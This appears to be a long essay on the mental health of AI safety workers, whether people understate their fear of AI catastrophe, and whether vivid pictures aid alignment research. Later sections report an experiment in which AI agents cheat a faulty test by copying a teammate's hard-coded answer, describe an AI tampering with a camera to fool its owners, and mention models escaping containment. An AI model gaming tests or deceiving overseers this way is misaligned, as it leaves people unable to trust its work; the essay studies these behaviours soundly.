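| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs had symptoms of a disorder, as did 17% of PhD students in the meta-analysis |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% of postdocs had symptoms of a disorder, as did 24% of PhD students in the meta-analysis |
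| Thinking of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of their mental health at work |

Most of the questions differed between the two columns. Worrying about one's work is much milder than having symptoms of an anxiety disorder, so 54% and 39% can't be compared. Disorders are a better comparison, because Greenberg also asked about them and found very few. If that held up in a larger sample, people working on existential risk would be in better mental health than PhD students.

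The commenter warned that people in AI safety have a reason to blame their exhaustion on the fate of humanity rather than on long hours, perfectionism and competition for jobs, because it is more flattering. Doing so may also stop them from trying dull remedies that already exist elsewhere.

Someone else replied that the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. Academics have low pay, little security and too much competition for jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are as unhappy as academics without having these problems, something else must be making them unhappy, most likely the subject they work on.

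This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many of them aren't. One estimate found about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025, while organisers of training fellowships expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research places in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a fellowship may last three months and a job may last for years, but they suggest that many newcomers are passing through temporary posts. Among 647 people who had done one of nine fairly advanced fellowships, about a fifth had also done another.

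MATS, one of the best-known of these programmes, used to accept about 15% of applicants but has recently accepted 4% to 7%. It followed one group of 18 for five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is too small to represent the whole field, but anyone in it could have had trouble relaxing for reasons unrelated to extinction.

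Bad management may add to the strain. An organiser who spent the summer of 2026 in a Bay Area office shared by several AI safety groups found that junior people often didn't know what their seniors expected of them. Some of the seniors were brilliant in an emergency but unreliable about ordinary tasks. The organiser guessed that a field where everything feels like an emergency will reward skill in a crisis and neglect everyday reliability. One newcomer who had arrived ready to change their whole life for the cause burned out quickly and went back towards a conventional career, though the organiser didn't think the workload alone explained it. A senior manager suggested that people in the field could burn out without working especially long hours, because those who think they are preventing a catastrophe always have a reason to keep working.

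Working conditions can't explain the distress of people who don't work in the field. A parent who commented on the psychotherapist's list learned about the danger from AI only after their second child was born. The parent wasn't a researcher and didn't think they could help. They couldn't stop feeling that they had brought their children into the world just before a disaster, and that they were to blame for whatever the children would suffer.

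### A community that admires overwork

People may also overwork because their friends admire it. Greenberg told Rodriguez that in a community that values doing good, people can come to feel that they earn respect by being the hardest worker. They may end up competing over who can exhaust themselves the most, even after it stops impressing anyone. He doubts that anybody wants the community to be like this. Rodriguez had always told herself that she worked hard purely for the results, but found that she wanted to be admired for it.

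Alarm can also bring status. One reader of Valentine's 2022 post described friends who announced the end of the world whenever a company released a new model. Being the most worried showed that a person was clever enough to see the danger, so each had a reason to sound a little more worried than the last. The reader thought their claims would collapse only when someone predicted the end of the world within a month, and perhaps not even then.

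This kind of competition is hard to escape for people whose whole social life is inside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the Bay Area that people couldn't have a conversation about anything but AI, even at parties. The organiser in the shared office described people who worked and ate lunch with AI safety colleagues, went home to housemates in the same field and saw the same crowd at the weekend. Both they and the organiser liked much of this, but it left them with nowhere to go when they wanted to think about something else.

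Valentine blames the community's strategy too. For about two decades, he says, it has tried to frighten people into giving money, recruiting others or doing alignment research. He argues that fear makes sense in a sudden emergency such as a house fire, but that when a danger unfolds over many years, fear exhausts people without making them safer. When he joined in 2011, people were excited about becoming saner and more capable, and perhaps sharing that with the world. That hope faded, and he thinks nothing replaced it. He now hears people ask whether it is ethical to have children and say there is no point in saving for retirement.

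Blaming the community is difficult because its norms depend on what its members believe. They admire long hours because they think the work is urgent and a lot depends on it. According to Kommersant, a former employee of the UK institute told the Financial Times that believing one is working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. If that is right, the belief does much of its harm through managers and colleagues, and a person who held it in a calmer workplace might be fine.

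Distance from the community doesn't reliably help, however, because it may mean swapping friends who talk about nothing but AI for friends who think it's a strange thing to worry about. One of the psychotherapist's sketches describes a scientist who lives far from any centre of AI safety work and has nobody to talk to about it. When he brings it up at his aunt's birthday party, his family are mildly curious and then lose interest. Someone who had worked on the issue outside the Bay Area wrote that even thinking about it was a bit maddening, because almost nobody around them understood. In Greenberg's survey, 32% reported loneliness, and the therapists Rodriguez spoke to said that friends and relatives often thought their clients were alarmist or in a cult.

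### How to find out which it is

None of the evidence so far comes from following the same people over time. A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested starting simply, by measuring how people feel before and after they become convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and again if they stop believing it. The reader proposed PANAS, a standard questionnaire about good and bad moods. Researchers who don't trust self-reports could also record heart rates with a smartwatch.

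Introductory courses on AI risk would be a good place to test whether the belief itself causes distress, since many of the students haven't yet made up their minds. Researchers could ask students about their mood, their history of anxiety and how likely they think a catastrophe is, first at the start of the course and again at the end, six months later and two years later. If the belief itself does harm, students whose estimates rose should feel worse than classmates whose estimates stayed the same. If the distress comes mostly from older anxiety, the students who feel worst at the end should be those who felt bad at the start, and calm students should stay fairly calm even when the course convinces them.

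The fellowships reject most applicants, so researchers could test whether the jobs cause distress by comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed out. The two groups should be very similar, and nearly everyone in them already takes the risk seriously. If the fellows are more distressed than the rejected applicants over the next year, the cause is probably something about the work or the people they work with. Rejection is painful too, which could hide the effect for the first few months, so the researchers would have to follow both groups for longer than that. They could then separate the effect of the work from that of the community by comparing fellows who moved to the Bay Area with fellows who did the same job from home, although people who choose to move may differ from those who stay.

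Such a study would need far more people than Greenberg's survey, which had at most 110. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other became seriously anxious, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to keep track of people who leave the field. Otherwise, the people it harmed most would be missing from the results, and those who stayed would look healthier as a group every year.

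They should also measure each person many times. Greenberg points out that people whose parents or partners have died don't feel equally sad all day. They may eat breakfast without thinking of the death and feel overwhelmed in the afternoon. A single questionnaire might make someone seem to be coping well if they filled it in at breakfast, or in crisis if they filled it in the day after a frightening new model came out.

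## Whether people are more affected than they say

Spencer Greenberg's survey could count only the feelings that people knew about and were willing to report, and Anna Salamon suspects that such a count would miss some. Many people who told her that AI risk was "only abstract" to them burst into tears or showed some other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. She took this to mean that people are sometimes more affected than they think.

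She doesn't say what she asked or how many people stayed calm. If, for example, five out of twenty cried, the other fifteen may have described themselves accurately.

Tears are also weaker evidence of hidden distress than they seem. A woman whose father is in good health may cry if a friend asks what she would say at his funeral. That shows she loves him, not that she has been grieving all year without noticing. Someone might likewise cry when Salamon asks about their daughter's future, even if they had slept well every night before the conversation. A constant feeling could harm a person's sleep and judgement, but one that appears only in response to such questions probably won't.

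Anyone who has hundreds of these conversations will also notice which questions get a reaction, and will tend to ask them again. Salamon tells a similar story about tutoring, where she learned to draw nods from her students without meaning to. After twelve years, she may have partly learned which questions make people cry.

The tears may be about something other than AI. Kaj Sotala traced most of his own disruption to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. He uses the term "exiles", from Internal Family Systems therapy, for painful feelings that a person is desperate to keep buried. Ideas about the Singularity reinforced the part of him that thought he was worthless, and he recovered fully only when he dealt with that part directly. Someone like him would be more affected than they thought, but might cry just as hard if asked whether they had done enough for their sick mother.

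Salamon could have tested this by asking some people about AI and others about nuclear war or a parent's death. If about as many people cried in each group, their tears would be little evidence of feelings specific to AI. Researchers can also compare what people say about their feelings with their physical reactions, what they tell colleagues in private, or how they live.

### Calm words and a racing heart

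Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied people who say they are calm when their bodies suggest otherwise. In *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles*, Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979) recorded heart rate, skin response and forehead muscle tension in 40 male students during a phrase association task. They sorted the students using two questionnaires, on anxiety and defensiveness (how keen a person is to present themselves well). They treated students who reported little anxiety as truly calm if they weren't defensive, and as "repressors" if they were very defensive.

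The repressors were more stressed than the truly calm students on all three bodily measures. Three measures of behaviour, including reaction time and how much the students avoided the content of the phrases, showed the same difference. A group who said they were fairly anxious seemed to fall in between, so some of the men who said they weren't anxious reacted more strongly than men who said they were. With 40 students in three groups, each group had only about 13 men.

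*The relationship between two types of impaired emotion processing* calls this a widely replicated finding and estimates that up to 20% of people outside clinical groups are repressors. One theory is that repressors react to a threat very quickly, which sets off the bodily response, and then turn their attention away before they consciously feel anxious. That would closely match Salamon's description.

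If a fifth of all people are repressors, they make up more than a fifth of the people who say they are calm. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 are repressors, 40 are truly calm and 40 are openly anxious. Sixty will say they are calm, and a third of those will be wrong. Both figures of 40 are hypothetical, and 20 is the high end of the estimate, but the share could be large enough to explain some of Salamon's conversations.

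A repressor's physical reaction may depend on who is watching. In *Repressive Coping and Verbal-Autonomic Response Dissociation* (Newton and Contrada, 1992), women gave a speech about themselves to either one researcher or what they believed were three. The repressors' hearts sped up more than their reports of distress would suggest, but only in front of the larger audience. With both audiences, the openly anxious women reported more distress than their heart rates reflected. So some people who say they are terrified of AI may be less physically stressed than they sound.

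Later results have been less clear. Exner, Kampa and colleagues (2023), in *Repressive and vigilant coping styles in stress and relaxation*, gave 96 students five and a half minutes of timed mental arithmetic. They worked alone while a computer played explosions at up to 93 decibels and showed them frightening or disgusting pictures. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute on average. Repressors rated their stress about one point lower on a scale from 0 to 9 than people who habitually watch for threats, both before and during the test. But their heart and blood pressure responses were not significantly larger than anyone else's, and the small difference in heart rate was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

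Exner and colleagues suggest that the gap between reported and physical stress may appear only when people feel that others are judging them. Most earlier experiments used speeches or similar tasks, and most found a gap. But Oskis, Smyth and colleagues (2019) also used a social test in *Repressors exhibit lower cortisol reactivity to group psychosocial stress*. Their repressors reported less stress and also released less cortisol, a stress hormone, so they seem to have been calm, as they said.

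If judgement by others does matter, Salamon asked her questions in the conditions most likely to produce a gap between how affected people were and how affected they said they were. Talking about the end of the world with someone who has given her career to preventing it is more like giving a speech than doing sums alone. The same people may have been much calmer at home, where the subject didn't come up.

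None of these experiments involved AI. *Stress–Heart Rate Coherence and Well-Being* measures how closely a person's reported stress follows their heart rate through the stages of a stressful task. Researchers could take the same measurements while people in the field watched a talk about extinction, and check whether those who call the topic abstract report less stress than their heart rates suggest. Because excitement also raises heart rate, the researchers would need to show the same people an equally gripping talk about something harmless for comparison.

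### What staff say in private

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". Unlike Salamon's acquaintances, who didn't seem to know how strongly they felt, the people Coxon described know they are afraid but don't tell reporters.

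Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. So did Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on how people can supervise very capable AI systems. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could be because they know more, or because they have spent longer among people who fear AI.

The New York Times saw some of the messages staff sent one another after the resignation. According to its report, carried by The Straits Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat" public and called this a good thing. A dozen employees at several companies described encrypted chats and private dinners about the risks, and some joked that they had lost count of the groups they belonged to. Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, said people had kept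 quiet for a long time for fear of seeming too alarmist.

People in the industry were already discussing the risk publicly. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had spoken of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". More than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies had signed a petition in late July for some way to slow the technology down. People seem to have saved mostly their fear for private conversations, and an executive who says "25%" in an interview can sound detached.

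Twelve people willing to tell a newspaper about their worries are not a representative sample of thousands of employees. Coxon himself didn't think everyone was secretly frightened, and wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes.

His own actions are harder to dismiss. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, and staff there must stay six months before they own any of their shares. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value, although he still has shares in OpenAI. People rarely give up money over a fear they are faking. He told an interviewer that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped", and that he had become more worried after incidents such as OpenAI's models escaping containment in July and hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

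### Fear that grows in company

A sincere fear can still be exaggerated. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, thinks Coxon's claim is preposterous and gives several reasons people believe such things. They spend their time with others who expect doom, and they get more attention the more doom they predict. Films about murderous robots make the story familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for understanding. Hamiel also thinks AI companies welcome the predictions of doom, because investors will pay for a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity. If the head of one company says his AI could end the world, the head of another has to say the same or his models will seem worse.

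Coxon and Leahy describe executives who sound more frightened in private than in public. If the fear were mainly advertising, we would expect the opposite. Advertising could explain why companies mention the risk at all, but it is a poor explanation for messages that staff didn't expect outsiders to read.

Hamiel's point about company is a better explanation for those messages. Even a private group chat has an audience, so what people write there may not be what they really feel. It is easy to agree with a colleague everyone is praising, and someone who is slightly worried may read ten alarming messages and write another. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the companies about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He evidently thinks groups can talk themselves into fear, at least of their rivals.

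A reporter could get closer to the truth by surveying employees anonymously about how often they feel afraid and having them guess how their colleagues answered. If most people guess too low, staff have been hiding their fear from one another. If they guess too high, group chats have made everyone sound more frightened than they are.

### Large risks and ordinary lives

Other people seem less affected than their stated beliefs would imply. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey from March 2024 that asked 251 Americans about extinction from any cause. About 66% said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% said good. The median estimate of its likelihood was 5%.

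A 5% chance of losing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year over the century. Yet when people ranked eight issues by importance for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average. Healthcare came first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and only transport and car crashes ranked below extinction.

Extinction ranked sixth on average, but people disagreed a lot about where to put it. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of spread, was 2.73. It would have been about 2.29 if people had spread their answers evenly from first place to last. Many people must therefore have put extinction at or near the top of the list, and even more must have put it at or near the bottom.

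People's answers also depended heavily on the question. In an earlier survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society when the question mentioned no other issue. The same people's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, but the median chance they said would justify putting it first was 30%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in a registered experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The researchers hoped this would make people notice how much worse it would be to lose everyone on earth. The question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it hardly changed people's choices between spending on preventing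 extinction and spending on issues such as healthcare. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In another experiment, which wasn't registered, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply a probability by its stakes didn't shift people's priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Estimates that change this much after such short training probably weren't firm beliefs. People who say "5%" and then rank extinction below law and order may have made up the number when surveyed, rather than ignoring something they believe.

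The rankings also have reasonable explanations. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future, and that others may doubt that anyone can find actions that would work. A ranking is only an opinion, so the study doesn't show whether people's beliefs affect what they do.

Pensions might seem a better test. Someone who says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and still saves for retirement, can look as though they don't mean it. But suppose their employer adds $50 to every $100 they save. Ignoring investment growth, and counting a dollar in old age as worth a dollar now, saving is worthwhile as long as:

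(1 − chance of extinction) × $150 > $100

Saving for a pension makes sense until the chance of extinction before retirement reaches one in three, so a person who believes in a 10% risk should keep paying in. The nuclear strategists at RAND who didn't bother with their pensions must have expected a much higher risk, or else the vividness of their work swayed them.

Having a child doesn't show that a person secretly dismisses the risk either. Parents might think a 90% chance of a long life is good enough, or that a short, happy life is still worth living. The therapists whom Luisa Rodriguez consulted do have clients who struggle over children and retirement, so the belief does affect some people's plans. To find out how much, researchers would need to ask many people in the field for their risk estimates and savings rates. If people who say 50% save as much as people who say 5%, their estimates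 aren't having much effect on them.

Staying in a job is harder to interpret. Marks wrote that AI developers carry on despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals, though many "desperately" want to slow down. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. Another employee might give the same reason but stay mainly for the salary. Coxon trained models for three years before he left, and for much of that time an outsider judging only by his behaviour would have thought he wasn't very worried.

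### Whether to keep it abstract

The best evidence that people understate their reaction to AI is about what they say in public. Reporters have seen the messages, named colleagues have backed Coxon's account of the danger, and Leahy has a plausible explanation for the silence. But staff hiding their fear from the press isn't evidence for Salamon's more interesting claim, that people are wrong about their own feelings. Her evidence for that is her conversations and laboratory research. The research shows that it can happen, but mostly in students giving speeches, and some results go the other way.

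Salamon gives two reasons for doubting the advice to think about Singularity scenarios only abstractly, one of which is that the subject affects people emotionally more than they intend or realise. If that were true of nearly everyone, the advice would be useless. But it seems more likely to be true of a minority, so most people who say the subject is abstract to them can probably keep treating it that way without building up hidden distress.

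Trying to uncover the feelings of the minority wouldn't necessarily help them. Mancini and Bonanno list repressive coping among the traits they link to resilience after bereavement, but Oskis and colleagues cite a study of heart patients in which people who coped this way had about twice the risk of outcomes such as death or a heart attack. Neither finding shows how a calm researcher would be affected if a colleague kept asking them about AI catastrophe until they cried.

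It would also be unfair to tell people that they must be secretly terrified. If both tears and calm are taken as proof of hidden fear, nothing they do could count as evidence that they are fine.

A researcher who wants to keep the subject abstract can instead look for signs that don't depend on describing their feelings. One sign in Weinberger's repressors was that they avoided the content of the phrases. A researcher might notice that they keep putting off a paper that describes a disaster in detail, or ask their partner whether they have been sleeping badly or snapping at people since they took the job. These signs could have other causes, such as a new baby or a bad manager. But if the researcher finds no such changes at home or at work, they can reasonably believe their own account of how they feel.

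## What a vivid picture of the problem does for research

Salamon thinks researchers who keep AI risk abstract may do worse work, even if they are as calm as they say. In her view, a puzzle is easier to work on when people can picture it concretely. She guesses that this is as true of alignment as of other sciences, and she takes her examples from mathematics and physics.

### Knowing the words without the thing

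One of her examples comes from Richard Feynman's time teaching future science teachers in Brazil. Feynman (1997), in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, recalls giving them strips of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction. He asked how they could find that direction with a single strip, and nobody knew. He then asked about Brewster's angle, the angle at which light reflects off a surface completely polarised (all vibrating one way). They recited the definition, the formula and the direction of the vibration. The classroom overlooked a bay, and water polarises reflected light this way, but none of them had thought to look out of the window. He told them to look at the bay through the strip and turn it, and they were amazed.

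In an oral exam, a student at the engineering school correctly worked out how far a sheet of glass shifts a ray of light sideways. Feynman then asked him what would happen to the image if he looked at something on the table through a book made of glass and tilted the book. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is what happens with a mirror. He didn't realise that the answer he had calculated a few minutes earlier applied here.

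Mathematicians can have the same trouble with their own subject. William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) lists several ways to think about a derivative, the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. One is a set of rules for symbols, which give 2x as the derivative of x², or 6 at x = 3. Another is to look at the graph under a stronger and stronger microscope. If x goes from 3 to 3.001, x² goes from 9 to 9.006001, about six times as far. Someone who knows only the rules may not know what to do with a graph that has a sharp corner, but someone who imagines the microscope can see that the corner stays a corner at any magnification, so the graph has no single slope there.

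Jacques Hadamard asked mathematicians living in America what went through their minds while they worked, and published the answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Practically all of them avoided thinking in words, and most avoided algebraic symbols. They used vague images, usually visual ones. Albert Einstein wrote to him that his thinking began with images and something like muscular sensations, and that he had to search laboriously for words afterwards.

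Hadamard described his own images for the proof that there is always a bigger prime number. To find one bigger than 11, multiply all the primes up to 11 and add one:

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311

Dividing 2,311 by any of those five primes leaves a remainder of one, so any prime that divides it must be bigger than 11. Hadamard pictured the primes up to 11 as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and the product plus one as a second point just beyond the first. He pictured the new prime as a place between the mass and the first point.

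Hadamard used the images to hold the steps of the argument together, but he took no facts about numbers from them. He was right not to, because the new prime is 2,311 itself, and anyone who trusted the picture would look for it in the wrong place. He thought such images had to be vague "so as not to be deceptive."

These are successful people's accounts of their own thinking, and they may have been wrong about how they worked. Hadamard also discussed only people who had made significant discoveries. If failed mathematicians see cloudy masses and points too, the images don't explain anyone's success. George Birkhoff, one of the greatest mathematicians of the time, was an exception who pictured algebraic symbols and worked with those. According to *Cultures of Creativity*, the psychologist Toulouse studied Henri Poincaré and found that he usually didn't use visual images in his most creative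 work. So the evidence shows that many excellent researchers rely on pictures but some don't need them.

Feynman's students are better evidence that something goes wrong when people can't connect a term with anything they might see. He asked them questions they should have been able to answer, and they couldn't.

### One alignment problem, stated and pictured

If people reward a system for passing a check that measures their goal imperfectly, the system may pass the check without meeting the goal. This abstract statement of an alignment problem is true and important, and a student could quickly learn to recite it.

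An AI agent in a team of four might have to write a small program that passes a set of tests, one of which mistakenly expects 7 when the correct answer is 8. The agent's instructions forbid it to write code just to satisfy a particular test. It writes a correct program, which fails the faulty test. In the file that lists the team's work, it then finds that a teammate's program checks for that one test and returns 7, and that this program is marked "accepted".

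The scene raises questions that an experimenter could answer. Would the agent have cheated if it had been working alone? Did it cheat because it saw the cheat itself, or because it saw the word "accepted" beside it? Would it still have cheated if the word had been "rejected"? If another teammate objects in the group chat, does it matter whether the cheat has already been accepted? Will the agent cheat on its next job, when nobody else is cheating?

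A careful person could reach some of these questions from the abstract statement, but the statement doesn't mention a teammate, a label or the order of events. Researchers could test how much the scene adds by giving half of a class the statement and the other half the scene, then asking independent judges which half came up with better experiments.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments that answer all these questions. The predictions came from research on how people follow the behaviour of their group, so the study is no evidence that picturing a scene produces good experiments. It does provide real answers to compare with the picture. Each agent worked on a problem with one faulty test, so that every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. These results are all from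 one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Question | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Do agents cheat when working alone? | 7% cheated |
| Do they cheat after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat? | 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work |
| Does the label matter? | Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the file said an audit had reversed the acceptance |
| Do rejected cheats spread? | 34% cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected |
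| Does a teammate's warning help? | After a warning, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it had been accepted |
| Does the cheating carry over? | On a new problem, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who hadn't |

Some of these numbers could give a company practical guidance that it couldn't get from the abstract statement alone. A warning works much better before the system accepts the cheat than after, so a company that wants agents to warn one another should have them do it before the automatic check runs.

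But the abstract statement was more useful than the picture on one point. In the first round, when the file was empty and there was no teammate to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated anyway. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence. Someone absorbed in the scene would be watching the teammate and might never think to test the instructions, where someone who remembered only that systems exploit imperfect checks would have looked first.

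### Where a human picture misleads

Most people who imagine the scene will picture the agent as a junior employee, because employees are familiar. This picture fits some of the results. People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, which is why Vaid expected the accepted label to matter.

The comparison with employees does not fully hold. An employee who sees a colleague get caught will usually be more careful, but agents that saw a rejected cheat still seem to have cheated more than agents working alone (34% against 7%, though the figures come from different experiments). Vaid suggests that the file gives agents a method as well as permission, since it shows that every correct program fails and includes a program that passes.

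An employee might also be swayed by a persuasive colleague, but the agents cheated about as often when the cheating teammate recommended its approach in the chat (53 of 84) as when it said nothing (54 of 84). The tendency to cheat was also mostly confined to one conversation, whereas an employee who learns that cheating works will remember it the next day. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% who cheated without any such history.

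Picturing "an agent" also makes different models seem alike. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses real cases in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from one another through a message board. It points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have been honest to begin with. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. But they can't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

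A picture once misled Feynman himself. *How would you have answered Richard Feynman's challenge?*, a discussion on a physics forum, quotes his story of betting mathematicians that he could tell whether any theorem was true if they explained it in terms he understood. They told him that they could cut an orange into a finite number of pieces and put it back together as big as the sun. He said that was impossible, and when they told him it was a theorem, he protested that they had said an orange, and nobody can cut the peel thinner than atoms. He was right about oranges, but the theorem is about an idealised solid that has no atoms. Similarly, someone who pictures an AI agent as an employee unintentionally assumes that it has a memory and a reputation to protect.

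Thurston warns that detailed pictures can get in the way of intuition, and Hadamard preferred vague ones. A researcher could apply this by picturing only the known facts about the agent, such as the file it reads and the test it has to pass, and leaving out its feelings until an experiment gives a reason to include them.

Detail causes another problem, which is that it can make a story seem more likely. Suppose someone imagines an AI catastrophe in five steps, and each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before:

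0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Adding a sixth step would make the story more vivid but cut its probability to about 26%. Since feelings about a risk depend more on how vividly people imagine it than on its probability, the person may find the longer story more convincing even though it is less likely.

A vivid example can leave out important evidence, as Vaid's networks of 256 agents show. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That result makes it easy to imagine cheating spreading through a whole company, but on the next problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

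### Drifting towards easy problems

A vivid picture of the problem might also help researchers by keeping them focused on the right one. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks they choose problems they can make progress on over those likely to decide whether humanity survives.

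One of the hard problems is called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that its owners watch through a camera. A thief, or the AI itself, could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The owners want the AI to report what it knows about the diamond, but they can only reward it according to what they see, which is the photograph.

Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Carol, who starts on this problem and wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on the camera at all. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She comes up with a reason for switching only afterwards, for example that the easier work will help with today's systems. He thinks that if someone talked her out of that reason, she would quickly find another.

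Feeling the stakes might help researchers ask whether their project matters. People often put off asking whether to leave a job or a partner because the answer might be painful and would mean admitting they had wasted years, and researchers have the same motive to avoid asking about their work. If Carol could vividly imagine the owners congratulating each other in front of a photograph while the real diamond was gone, and then imagine that the diamond was humanity's future, she might find it harder to avoid the question.

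Wentworth would instead recruit more people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He thinks Carol turns away because she can't see how to approach the problem, and that people with that skill often can. In his experience, nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, making Carol care more would make her feel worse without showing her how to approach the problem.

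He also thinks most of the drift comes from who stays in the field, not from people turning away or lacking courage. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the diamond problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He soon has some modest results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying him.

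Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, and half choose hard problems. After a year, funders renew the grants of everyone with results, who are 10% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones:

Hard: 50 × 0.1 = 5 people

Easy: 50 × 0.8 = 40 people

Only 5 of the remaining 45, or 11%, are working on hard problems. Now suppose that a vivid sense of the stakes persuades 80 of the 100 to choose hard problems in the first place:

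Hard: 80 × 0.1 = 8 people

Easy: 20 × 0.8 = 16 people

A third of the people who remain now work on hard problems, which is an improvement. But 72 of the 80 brave people have lost their grants, and the field has shrunk from 45 people to 24. If funders had instead renewed people on hard problems as readily as everyone else, half the field would have been working on those problems with no change in how anyone felt.

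A LessWrong commenter, in *I may write a longer response, but a bunch of points now*, reads Wentworth as saying that people should respond to incentives by bringing the argument for doom into their bargaining with themselves. The commenter can believe Wentworth does this sensibly, but thinks most people find it much easier to follow a policy their incentives already favour. Asking them to keep giving up rewards some part of them badly wants puts them under strain.

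Other readers accept only part of Wentworth's diagnosis. One reviewer of his post agrees that searching under the streetlight is sometimes a problem, but thinks much of what he criticises is people sensibly choosing problems they can solve. Another reader finds his account of the drift insightful, but thinks people with good enough taste can also do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without constantly confronting the whole problem. Wentworth doesn't try to prove in the post that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, so anyone who disagrees about that has little reason to accept his diagnosis.

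His account of Carol supports using pictures, even though he doesn't recommend it. "The training signal may come apart from the quantity of interest" gives her very little to start from, while the photograph in front of the camera gives her something to try, though she may not get far. Whoever put it there knew that the diamond and its image were different, so she can ask whether an AI that tampers with a camera must keep track of both, and whether researchers could find that difference inside the model.

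### Results that nobody pictured

Physics seems to supply the best counterexample to Salamon's claim. Send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, and count how many land at each spot on a screen behind it. Anyone who pictures electrons as tiny balls will expect the two slits to add up. If either slit alone delivers one electron a minute to some spot, both should deliver two. In fact, some spots get four and others get none. Physicists get the right answer by giving each route a number, which can be negative, then adding the numbers and squaring the total. In the simplest case:

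(1 + 1)² = 4

(1 − 1)² = 0

Werner Heisenberg found his version of quantum theory in 1925 by giving up on picturing how electrons move inside atoms and working instead with measurable quantities, such as the frequencies of the light that atoms emit.

A year later, Erwin Schrödinger produced a version based on waves, which many physicists found easier to use because they could picture it, though nobody has found a picture that makes the electrons' behaviour seem ordinary. But physicists could always use the theory to predict what would appear on the screen, which is the connection Feynman's students in Brazil couldn't make. Quantum theory shows that people can do without a picture of the hidden mechanism as long as they know what to expect to see.

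Proofs by AI are a newer challenge. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that model may not have pictured anything. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but declared that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

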